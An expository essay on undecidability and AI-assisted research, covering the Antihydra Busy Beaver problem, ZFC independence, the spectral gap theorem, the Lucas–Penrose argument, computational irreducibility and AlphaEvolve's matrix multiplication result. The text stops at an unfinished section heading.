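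This resembles the Collatz problem, a well-known open question in arithmetic about repeatedly applying a rule to a positive whole number. The rule halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Every starting number anyone has tried eventually leads to 1, but nobody can prove that all of them do. In both problems, the next step depends on whether the current number is odd or even, and nobody knows how to control the pattern of odd and even numbers over a long run. John Conway proved in 1972 that for a broader class of such rules, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. His result explains why nobody expects a general method to settle Antihydra, though it doesn't make Antihydra undecidable, since Antihydra is a single question.

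Almost everyone who has looked at Antihydra believes that it runs forever. Suppose that odd and even values were as random as coin tosses. The score would then rise by 2 or fall by 1 with equal probability, and so gain half a point per move on average. Let P(*n*) be the probability that a score of *n* ever falls to −1. Then

P(*n*) = ½ P(*n* − 1) + ½ P(*n* + 2),

and the solution is P(*n*) = *r*^(*n*+1), where *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Simulations have applied the rules 2^38 times, by which point the score is above 2^37, just as the coin-toss model predicts. The chance of ever losing such a lead would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

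But the values of *b* are not random, since each is determined by the one before, and no theorem shows that they must behave like coin tosses. A proof would need only the weaker fact that odd values never make up more than two-thirds of the total, but nobody can prove even that. BusyBeaverWiki connects the difficulty to an older open problem. The values of *b* equal *K* · (3/2)^*i*, rounded down, minus 3, where *K* is a constant and *i* counts the moves. Kurt Mahler asked in 1968 about the same kind of sequence: whether, for some positive number *ξ*, the part of *ξ* · (3/2)^*i* after the decimal point stays below one half for every *i*. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, concludes that no known mathematical technique seems able to solve Antihydra. As of late October 2026, it remained unsolved.

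### Google DeepMind's search for machines like Antihydra

Researchers call a machine a holdout if nobody knows whether it halts. A Cryptid is a holdout whose halting depends on an arithmetic problem like Antihydra's. To find Cryptids, someone has to discover the rules hidden in a long run of 0s and 1s. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in October, describes a way to automate this work with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method has four stages, which the study illustrates with Antihydra.

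The first stage detects patterns. A program simulates a machine for 5 million steps and compresses each tape into blocks, so that 11011111111 becomes two 1s, a 0 and eight 1s. It then ignores the blocks' lengths and picks out the 100 most common arrangements.

Next, Gemini writes a short Python function to predict how the block lengths change between one occurrence of an arrangement and the next. Its first attempt can fit all the data and still be wrong. For Antihydra, the recorded run contains no case in which *a* is 0 and *b* is odd, so a function that fits the run will leave out the halting rule and output a block of length −1 in that case. To find such errors, Gemini can set up any tape and simulate the machine from there. If it tries *a* = 0 and *b* = 9, the machine halts, and Gemini can add the missing rule. Only functions that predict every recorded transition correctly go on to the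 third stage, in which Gemini writes an ordinary mathematical proof of each rule, then grades and revises its work up to four times.

In the last stage, Gemini agents translate the proofs into Lean. If a proof fails, they may change the rules, but not the definition of the machine or its starting configuration. Lean must confirm that each rule is correct and that the rules are complete, meaning that from the starting configuration onwards, every rule leads either to a halt or to a configuration that another rule covers. These checks make the result trustworthy even if Gemini made mistakes.

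The researchers applied the first two stages to 1,094 six-state holdouts and 69 holdouts from two smaller groups of machines that use more than two symbols. This gave 52 promising candidates, 50 of them with six states. The system proved complete sets of rules for 26 machines. For 15 of these (14 with six states), community members had already published similar rules or a related analysis, and the system's contribution was mostly the formal proof. The other 11, all with six states, had no published analysis.

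One of the eleven reduces to three counters, which start at (5, 2, 0). While the second and third counters are both above 0, each falls by 1 and the first rises by 6. When only one of them is at 0, other rules reassign all three numbers, sometimes according to whether the first is odd or even. The machine halts if the second and third are ever 0 at the same time. The counters begin

(5, 2, 0) → (8, 0, 1) → (5, 2, 5) → (11, 1, 4) → (17, 0, 3) → (5, 11, 1) → (11, 10, 0) → (14, 0, 9).

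For this machine and the other ten, the study proved that the machine halts if and only if its counters reach a halting combination, but it did not determine whether any of them halts. The proof replaces a question about a tape with a question about arithmetic, which may turn out to be easy or as hard as Antihydra's. Dos Santos and colleagues call the eleven machines Cryptids only provisionally, because they use a looser definition than the community, which also requires the arithmetic problem to be open and difficult. At the end of October, none of the eleven appeared in BusyBeaverWiki's lists of Cryptids and potential Cryptids.

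The four-stage pipeline also contributed less than the headline figure suggests. The researchers marked seven of the eleven as coming from a later round, in which a general-purpose research agent running the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash had access to all the earlier code and proofs and could choose which machines to work on.

Other AI systems have helped settle holdouts. The September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) largely credits AI solvers for a clear rise in solved six-state machines. The number of holdouts on mxdys's list, which counts equivalent machines once, fell from 964 on 8 September to 797 on 30 September and 608 on 30 October. The remaining machines presumably include the hardest ones, so the count may not keep falling at this rate.

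### Gödel's theorems and the limits of ZFC

A proof that a machine never halts must start from axioms. Mathematicians normally use ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, from which nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems about any system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that an algorithm can list. The first, in the stronger form that John Barkley Rosser later proved, is that there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute. The second is that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

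The second theorem leads to a Busy Beaver number that ZFC cannot determine. A Turing machine can go through all possible ZFC proofs one by one and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because that would prove ZFC's own consistency. Suppose the machine has *n* states and ZFC could prove that BB(*n*) = *B* for some particular number *B*. ZFC could also prove that the machine is still running after *B* steps, because checking this is a finite calculation. Together, these would prove that the machine never halts, which ZFC cannot do. So ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(*n*). The same is true of every larger *n*, because adding unused states to the machine does not change its behavior.

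In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) point out that before anyone had built such a machine, *n* could have been about 10 or more than a million, as far as anyone knew. Their machine had 7,910 states, and others have since made it much smaller. This table shows the main steps, taken from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

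| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | "Mira", using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

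In early November, mathematicians knew that the smallest *n* for which ZFC cannot determine BB(*n*) was between 6 and 215. The lower bound is 6 because BB(5) is known. The upper bound halved in ten days, partly because people used language models to find smaller machines and write the formal proofs.

Aaronson conjectured in a 2020 survey that ZFC cannot determine the value of BB(20). After a huge new lower bound for BB(6) appeared, a reader asked him at what n he now expected BB(n) to become independent of ZFC. He replied in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea, but that he should lower his earlier guess.

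There are three possibilities for Antihydra. It may halt, in which case a long enough run would show this. It may run forever and this may be provable in ZFC, in which case a program that lists all ZFC proofs would eventually print the right one, and the only obstacle is the computation the search requires. Or it may run forever although ZFC cannot prove it. Nobody knows which of these is true, and Dos Santos and colleagues call any link between the six-state Cryptids and the limits of ZFC speculative. A proof that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would show that it runs forever, because if it halted, its finite run could be written out as a ZFC proof that it halts.

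Long-standing open problems are sometimes solved, which also settles whether the corresponding machines halt. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia published a preprint with a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If his construction is correct, that machine runs forever, because Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's checker accepted the proof.

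Anyone who adds the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC can immediately prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But the extended system cannot prove its own consistency, and it still leaves some Busy Beaver numbers undetermined. Mathematicians have studied much stronger axioms, but no algorithm can list a consistent set of axioms that determines every BB(*n*).

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Some philosophers and physicists think that Gödel's theorems reveal a difference between people and machines. An editorial in The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* recently raised the possibility that the theorems limit what AI can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas developed the best-known version of the argument in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose extended it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes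 like this:

1. Suppose that some algorithm produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish. Call the corresponding formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician's reasoning is sound.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove a certain sentence G, which is true if F is consistent.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
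5. So she can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Since the reasoning applies to any F, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no algorithm matches the human mathematician. Penrose also hypothesizes that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate.

The weak point is the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. She may have good reasons to believe that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent, but F is supposed to describe everything she could ever prove, and a program that did this would presumably be enormous and unreadable. Experts have also been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems.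 Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that it contained a contradiction.

Penrose tried to avoid this objection in *Shadows of the Mind*. His mathematician supposes that she is F and, without inspecting F, derives a contradiction from that supposition and her confidence that her own methods are sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness can derive a contradiction from that certainty alone, whether or not she is a machine. If he is right, we can't infer anything about algorithms from Penrose's contradiction.

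In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more carefully that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or it can never solve certain problems about whole numbers. He believed the first but did not claim that his theorems proved it.

The argument has a further problem when used against AI systems in particular. Gödel's theorems concern what a consistent system can prove from fixed axioms. A language model can print "ZFC is consistent" as easily as a person can say it, and either might be wrong. It is unfair to require that the machine never make an error while letting the human guess, and if both must give proofs from the same axioms, both face the same limit.

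Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues still defend the argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), where they apply incompleteness to physics. They argue that no algorithmic theory could capture all physical truths, that the rest require a "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. This seems to confuse simulating a world with answering every question about it. Any laptop can run the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off, but no algorithm can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do.

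Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2006), in *A New Gödelian Argument for Hypercomputing Minds Based on the Busy Beaver Problem*, apply the idea to Radó's game, using a variant that counts the 1s left on the tape. They suggest that once people have found the value for *n* states, they will eventually find it for *n* + 1. If this is true for every *n*, people can in principle find all the values, which no Turing machine can do.

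The record so far gives this argument little support. People got from BB(4) to BB(5) by writing deciders and having a proof assistant check them, so the success shows what algorithms can do as much as what people can do. Finding BB(6) requires settling whether a machine called Antihydra halts, and both mathematicians and computers are stuck on it. Nobody claims to simply see the answer. For *n* = 215 and above, and possibly for smaller *n*, people would also need axioms beyond ZFC and some way of knowing that those axioms were true. A defender can fairly answer that people have been stuck for only two years and may yet succeed, and that Lucas and Penrose never claimed that people can solve every problem. But Bringsjord's version requires that people can find every Busy Beaver number, and the only evidence for that is a handful of small cases.

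## The spectral gap: an undecidable question in physics

A quantum system can have only certain energies. The state with the lowest energy is the ground state, and the spectral gap is the difference between its energy and the next lowest. Physicists mostly want to know what happens to the gap as a sample grows. If each atom takes one unit of energy to excite, independently of the others, the gap is one unit however many atoms there are. In other materials, the excitations are waves that spread through the whole sample. Larger samples allow longer waves, which have less energy, so the gap shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A material is gapped if its gap stays above some fixed positive value, and gapless if the possible energies merge into a continuous range just above the lowest one.

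Whether a material is gapped determines much of its behavior near absolute zero. In gapped materials, correlations weaken quickly with distance. A closing gap is the usual sign of a phase transition. Several famous problems are about gaps. Duncan Haldane conjectured in 1983 that certain chains of magnetic atoms are gapped, and the numerical evidence is strong, but no one has proved it. The Yang–Mills mass gap problem is a similar question about the fields that bind quarks together.

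*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no general method can solve all such problems.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns a square lattice with *L* × *L* sites. Each site has *d* possible states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. Three finite matrices therefore describe the material completely: one for single sites, one for neighbours in a row and one for neighbours in a column. Cubitt and colleagues constructed an infinite list of such materials, H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on, with the following property as *L* goes to infinity:

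- If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, H(*n*) has a gap of at least 1.
- If the machine never halts on input *n*, H(*n*) is gapless.

An algorithm that could tell gapped from gapless materials would therefore solve the halting problem. Excluding borderline cases would not make the spectral gap question decidable, because every material on the list is clearly gapped or clearly gapless.

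### How a lattice encodes a computation

A computation changes from step to step, but a ground state does not change at all. The construction gets around this with an idea of Richard Feynman's. A single quantum state can be a superposition of all the stages of a computation:

(1/√*T*) · (|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |*T* − 1⟩|ψ_(*T*−1)⟩)

Here ψ_*t* is the machine's configuration after *t* steps, and |*t*⟩ is a clock that labels it. The interactions add energy to any state in which one configuration does not follow from the one before, so the correct history has the lowest energy. Interactions between neighbours are enough, because a Turing machine changes its tape only next to its head.

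The input *n* can be arbitrarily large, but the matrices have a fixed size. Cubitt and colleagues therefore encode *n* in the value of a matrix entry, as an angle whose binary digits are the digits of *n*. The encoded computation first uses quantum phase estimation, a standard quantum algorithm, to read out the angle and write *n* on the tape, and then runs the universal machine on that input.

Next, halting has to affect the energy. An extra interaction adds energy to the machine's halting state, but this state is only a small part of a long superposition, so the effect fades as the history gets longer. The construction therefore repeats the computation all over the lattice. It uses Raphael Robinson's square tiles, which fit together only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are powers of 4, and each size recurs across the whole plane. One edge of every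 square holds the history of a copy of the machine, with a tape as long as the edge. If the machine halts, every square that is large enough adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the lattice grows. If the machine never halts, the total stays just below zero, after a fixed correction for the squares too small to hold the input.

The last step turns this difference in energy into the presence or absence of a gap. Each site gets one extra state, and the lattice has energy 0 when every site is in that state. A second system, already known to be gapless, is attached to the part that encodes the computation. If the machine halts, the energies of this combined part all rise to at least 1, leaving a gap above 0. If it never halts, they start at or just below 0 and form a continuous range, so there is no gap.

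### Chains and materials without edges

Chains of atoms are usually much easier to analyse than lattices, and polynomial-time algorithms can find properties of the ground state when the chain is gapped. Yet *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Johannes Bausch and colleagues, 2018) proved that the gap problem is undecidable for chains too. Non-repeating tilings do not exist in one dimension, so the proof uses marker states to divide the chain into segments. If the machine halts, the energy is lowest when the segments are just long enough for it to do so. In this construction, the chain is gapless if the machine halts and gapped otherwise. Some of these researchers, with other collaborators, have since shown that phase diagrams can be uncomputable, and that requiring the interactions to be symmetric does not generally remove the undecidability.

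These constructions fix what happens at the edges of the sample, and edges can have low-energy excitations of their own. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) studies a gap that depends only on the interior of an infinite material. It gives an algorithm whose upper bounds on this gap get as close to the true value as one likes. It also proves that no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds, and that no general formula shows how long the upper bounds take to converge. As in the halting problem, only one kind of answer can always be confirmed. If the gap is zero, a computer can eventually confirm that it is below any given positive number, such as 0.1, but if the gap is positive, there may be no way to confirm this by computation.

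### What the theorem means for real materials

Although the general problem is undecidable, the answer for any particular material is computable, because it is either "gapped" or "gapless" and one of two trivial programs prints it. However, Cubitt and colleagues show that for any consistent axioms that an algorithm can list, there are particular lattices that the axioms cannot prove to be either gapped or gapless. They write that their methods cannot pinpoint these lattices, but the machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction seems to give an example. If *n* encodes that machine and ZFC is consistent, H(*n*) is gapless, but ZFC cannot prove it.

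Every real sample is also finite, and the gap of a finite sample is always computable, but the computation can be too large to carry out. A lattice of *N* sites with two states each has 2^*N* basic configurations, so describing a single quantum state takes about 35 trillion numbers for 45 sites and about 10^30 for 100 sites.

Cubitt and colleagues call the materials in the proof "highly artificial" and expect *d*, the number of states per site, to be enormous. An arbitrarily small change to the angle that encodes *n* can also switch the material between gapped and gapless many times, so an experimenter who knows the angle to only ten digits does not know which H(*n*) describes the material.

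*Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding any energy ε > 0, however small, to each marker in the chain makes the gap problem decidable for the whole family. In the original chain, the energy added by a marker exactly cancels part of the energy of its segment, leaving a net reduction of at most 2^(−2^*w*) for a segment of *w* sites, measured relative to the strength of the marker interactions. Once ε exceeds this reduction, longer segments no longer lower the total energy, so a machine that halts late has the same effect as one that never halts. Checking a limited number of short chains is then enough to predict the gap. If ε is 10^−30, the cutoff is seven sites, barely enough to read in a two-digit input.

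The bulk construction is similarly sensitive. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional result is too, because its rigid tiling amplifies the energy without any exact cancellation. Nobody knows whether an undecidable family can remain undecidable under small disturbances of this kind.

### Why larger samples can still mislead

Physicists normally estimate the properties of an infinite material by extrapolating from larger and larger finite samples. This fails for the lattices H(*n*). If the machine halts on input *n*, H(*n*) looks gapless until its squares are large enough for the machine to halt, when a gap of 1 suddenly appears. No computable function of *n* gives an upper bound on the size at which this happens, because we could use such a bound to decide whether the machine halts.

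Sudden changes of this kind do not require an enormous *d* or finely tuned interactions. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015), in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, constructed lattices that have an entirely classical ground state up to a certain size and a highly entangled one beyond it. The gap stays constant until the change, so it cannot be used to predict it. With seven states per site, for example, the rows of the pattern repeat with periods of 3, 4 and 7 sites, so the whole pattern repeats every 84 sites. One local arrangement occurs once per 84-site period, and an interaction adds energy to it. A lattice can avoid this arrangement only up to a width of 84 sites.

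| States per site | Width at which the ground state changes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | Repeating pattern |
| 7 | 84 | Repeating pattern |
| 8 | 420 | Repeating pattern |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10^7 | Five-state busy beaver |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10^36534 | Six-state busy beaver |

The last two widths are calculated by dividing the longest runs known in 2015 for five-state and six-state Turing machines by √2. If the atoms were 0.3 nanometres apart, the lattice with nine states per site would change at a width of about one centimetre. The last entry is now far too low, because mxdys found a six-state machine in 2025 that runs vastly longer.

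Bausch and colleagues proved that the effect survives sufficiently weak disturbances and, for the repeating patterns, temperatures slightly above absolute zero. Misleading samples are therefore a more robust phenomenon than undecidability. Each lattice in the table is a single system with a definite answer, but anyone who extrapolated from small samples would get it wrong.

Extrapolation has also caused trouble with more natural models. The kagome antiferromagnet is a model of magnetic atoms arranged in a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence that it was gapped, but simulations of infinitely long cylinders in 2017 found signs that it was gapless. Xu and colleagues applied their algorithm to patches of up to 45 atoms and obtained an upper bound on the gap of 0.94*J*, where *J* is the strength of the interaction. This bound is compatible with both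 possibilities, and the calculation did not account for rounding errors. Nobody has shown that this question is related to undecidability, and it may simply be hard.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, makes a related argument about processes that run for a finite time. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome with much less computation than it takes to run the process step by step.

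His standard example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces a new row at every step. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 surrounded by 0s, Rule 30 produces the rows 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, with no obvious pattern. Finding its value after a billion steps by the direct method takes on the order of 10^18 cell updates. For some other automata, such as Rule 90, a short calculation with binary digits gives any cell directly. Wolfram conjectures that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof of one version of this conjecture.

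Irreducibility is weaker than undecidability, since the value after a billion steps can still be computed. It also differs from chaos, where small errors in the starting measurements grow, because here the starting row is known exactly.

In his 2024 essay "Can AI Solve Science?", Wolfram argues that irreducibility limits what AI can do for science, because a neural network, like a person, cannot predict the result of an irreducible process without working through its steps. This is true by definition, but it leaves open which natural processes are irreducible. Scientists also often need only an average or a rough prediction, which may be easy to compute. Wolfram expects every irreducible system to contain "pockets of computational reducibility", and he thinks science takes place in them.

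The lack of a shortcut to the outcome also doesn't prevent anyone from discovering the rule. The first four steps of Rule 30 contain all eight combinations in the table. Anyone who knows that each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours can read off the complete rule from those rows, but still has no quick way to find the billionth row. The spectral gap is similar in this respect, since the three matrices fully specify the rule.

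Svozil and Svozil (2016), in *Induction and physical theory formation as well as universal computation*, point out that no algorithm can infer the right rule for every computable process from its observed behaviour. They add that this does not rule out learning methods that work on actual physical phenomena. A learning program inside a toy universe such as the Game of Life might well find that universe's rules.

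### Does undecidability rule out a theory of everything?

In their 2025 paper on the theory of everything, Faizal and colleagues extend the Lucas–Penrose argument to physics and conclude that no algorithmic theory can capture all physical truths. They assume that a final theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, so some true statements would have no proof in the theory. They take these to include physical facts, such as the detailed microscopic states of black holes. They propose adding a "truth predicate", in effect a list of truths that no algorithm can generate. As empirical backing for it, they cite undecidable problems such as the spectral gap.

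Gödel's theorem implies that such a theory would leave some statements unproved, but not that any of those statements describe something observable. Physicists usually understand a theory of everything as a complete set of laws, which need not include a method for deriving every consequence. For example, the laws of the lattices H(*n*) are complete, even though no algorithm can determine all their gaps.

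The proposal also has weak empirical support. The spectral gap theorem is a mathematical result about an infinite family of infinite lattices, and nobody has observed an undecidable property in a laboratory. The truth predicate contains the missing answers by definition, but the proposal provides no way to find them.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) challenges the claim that the universe cannot be a simulation. It points out that undecidability would rule out a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and there is no evidence that it does. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) objects that an appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" is no longer physics. Even a sympathetic letter in the journal that published the original claim asks for a clearer account of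 this understanding, so that it does not seem to depend on human beings.

Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, argues that undecidability spreads from a whole system to its parts. Suppose that a function *f*_A describes the whole, *f*_B describes a part, and

*f*_A(*x*) = *z*(*f*_B(*x*), ψ(*x*)),

where *z* and ψ are computable. If *f*_A is uncomputable, then *f*_B must be uncomputable as well. This is correct, but it only restates the familiar fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function. Bulin concludes that models of subsystems cannot, in general, even approximate an undecidable system, which does not follow. The theorem applies only if one computable step leads from the part's output to the answer about the whole. The gap of every finite piece of H(*n*) is computable, and the undecidable question arises only in the limit of infinite size,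 which is not such a step.

### Does undecidability make experiments necessary?

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, claims that Gödel's theorems and Wolfram's irreducibility "guarantee" that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature. He infers that AI systems must do experiments or have access to their results. That conclusion is reasonable, but not because of Gödel's theorems or irreducibility.

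Experiments are necessary because many different laws and constants are logically possible, and only observation can show which ones describe our world. This would be true even if every question in mathematics were decidable. A trivial program can print the electron's mass to ten digits, but physicists had to measure the mass to know which digits it should print. Irreducibility does not make experiments necessary either, because an irreducible process can be simulated if its rule and starting state are known. At most, an experiment might need fewer resources than the simulation. Duraisamy's own historical example supports the simpler explanation, since Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment before Maxwell's equations existed.

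### Can an experiment answer an uncomputable question?

Suppose someone could build the lattices H(*n*) perfectly and measure their gaps at larger and larger sizes. If the machine halts on input *n*, a gap eventually appears, but running the machine on a computer would also show that it halts. If the machine never halts, no finite series of measurements can show that. The experiment might be faster than a computer, provided the material settles into its ground state, but it could answer only questions that a computer could also answer.

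Some physicists and philosophers have proposed hypercomputers, devices that could compute what no Turing machine can. The proposals include computers in unusual spacetimes, where an observer could receive the result of an infinitely long calculation, and analogue devices with unlimited precision. Bulin's theorem implies only that a hypercomputer would need an uncomputable part, though he believes it rules hypercomputers out. Redden makes the better objection that nobody has shown any of these designs to be physically possible. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly, so quantum computers are not hypercomputers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the much stronger conjecture that learning algorithms on ordinary computers can efficiently model the patterns found in nature.

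If nature did compute something uncomputable, this would be difficult to recognise. If a device appeared to solve the halting problem, nobody would have a general way to check its "never halts" answers, and an ordinary program could print any finite record of its answers. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory that explained why the device was reliable.

The same problem would arise if a constant of nature encoded the answers to an undecidable question. Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, whose first *n* binary digits contain enough information to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. If some measurable constant were equal to Ω, measuring its first 40 binary digits would in principle be enough to determine whether any program of up to 40 bits halts. But nobody could use the digits this way without knowing that the constant was Ω, and nobody could learn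 that from the digits alone.

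## Open problems in mathematics: when checking is cheap and search is costly

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann with a question about the cost of finding proofs. No algorithm can decide, for every formula *F* of first-order logic, whether *F* has a proof. But a machine can decide whether *F* has a proof that is *n* symbols long, because it can go through all the strings of *n* symbols and check each one. Gödel wrote ψ(*F*, *n*) for the number of steps this takes and

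φ(*n*) = max_*F* ψ(*F*, *n*)

for the number of steps on the hardest formula. He asked how fast φ(*n*) grows for the best possible machine.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need, as *n* grows, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length *n*. The number of steps grows at least in proportion to *n*. If it grew no faster than *k* · *n*, or even *k* · *n*², Gödel thought a machine could completely replace a mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. One would only have to choose *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that the letter came to light around 1989 and that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

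Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 20 symbols. The table compares a blind search through all strings with a method that needs 1,000 · *n*² steps (the 1,000 is arbitrary).

| Proof length *n* | Strings to check | Time at 10^18 checks per second | Steps at 1,000 · *n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^13 | 10 microseconds | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10^26 | 3 years | 400,000 |
| 30 | 10^39 | 3 × 10^13 years | 900,000 |
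| 3,000 (about a page) | 10^3903 | 4 × 10^3877 years | 9 billion |

Nobody has proved that the time needed must grow as fast as it does for blind search. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logical-formula problem for formulas whose clauses have three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the disproof is correct, the time grows no faster than 1.001^*n* or any other exponential, however slow, but it could still grow faster than every polynomial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the argument so experts could start working out what it means.

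Mathematicians regularly find proofs many pages long, so they cannot be searching blindly. The same is true of the AI systems that have recently solved open problems.

### How AlphaEvolve found a procedure with 48 multiplications

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7, but more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 · 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

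All procedures of this type have the same form. Let *a*₁, …, *a*₁₆ and *b*₁, …, *b*₁₆ be the entries of the two matrices. The procedure first computes 48 products,

*m_r* = (Σ_*i* *u_ri* *a_i*) · (Σ_*j* *v_rj* *b_j*),

and then combines them into the 16 entries of the answer, *c_k* = Σ_*r* *w_rk* *m_r*. It is correct if, for every *i*, *j* and *k*,

Σ_*r* *u_ri* *v_rj* *w_rk* = *T_ijk*,

where *T_ijk* is 1 if the schoolbook formula for *c_k* contains *a_i* *b_j*, and 0 otherwise. That makes 16³ = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. But there are 48 · 48 = 2,304 coefficients to choose. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1099 candidates.

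AlphaEvolve searched for a computer program that was good at finding coefficients, instead of going through the candidates directly. It started with an ordinary numerical optimiser, which picks random coefficients and uses gradient descent to reduce the error in the equations. Google's Gemini models proposed changes to the optimiser's code. An evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of multiplications for which it found an exact solution. The best versions went into a database, and later prompts included some of them for Gemini to build on.

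The search used the size of the error to determine which way to adjust the coefficients within each run. Between runs, it used the scores to identify which code changes had helped, and it also drew on Gemini's extensive knowledge of numerical methods.

Scores like these reward partial success, but a proof checker rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. Most open problems also require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, so there is no object like a list of coefficients to test.

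### The degree–diameter records

The best known solutions to a problem can improve quickly when solutions are easy to check. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network in which each node has at most *d* links and can reach every other node in at most *k* steps. For *d* = 3 and *k* = 2, the answer is 10 nodes. No larger network is possible because a node has at most 3 neighbours, each of which leads to at most 2 more, and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger values of *d* and *k*, nobody knows the answer. Finding a large network is hard, but checking one only requires computing the distances between its nodes.

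A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of *d* and *k*. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements between January and 7 October 2026, far more than in any earlier year for which the table's log lists updates. These replacements affected 80 of the 126 entries, some of them several times, and a replacement may add only a few nodes. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase. A new record also does not prove that the network is the largest possible.

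### The unit distance conjecture

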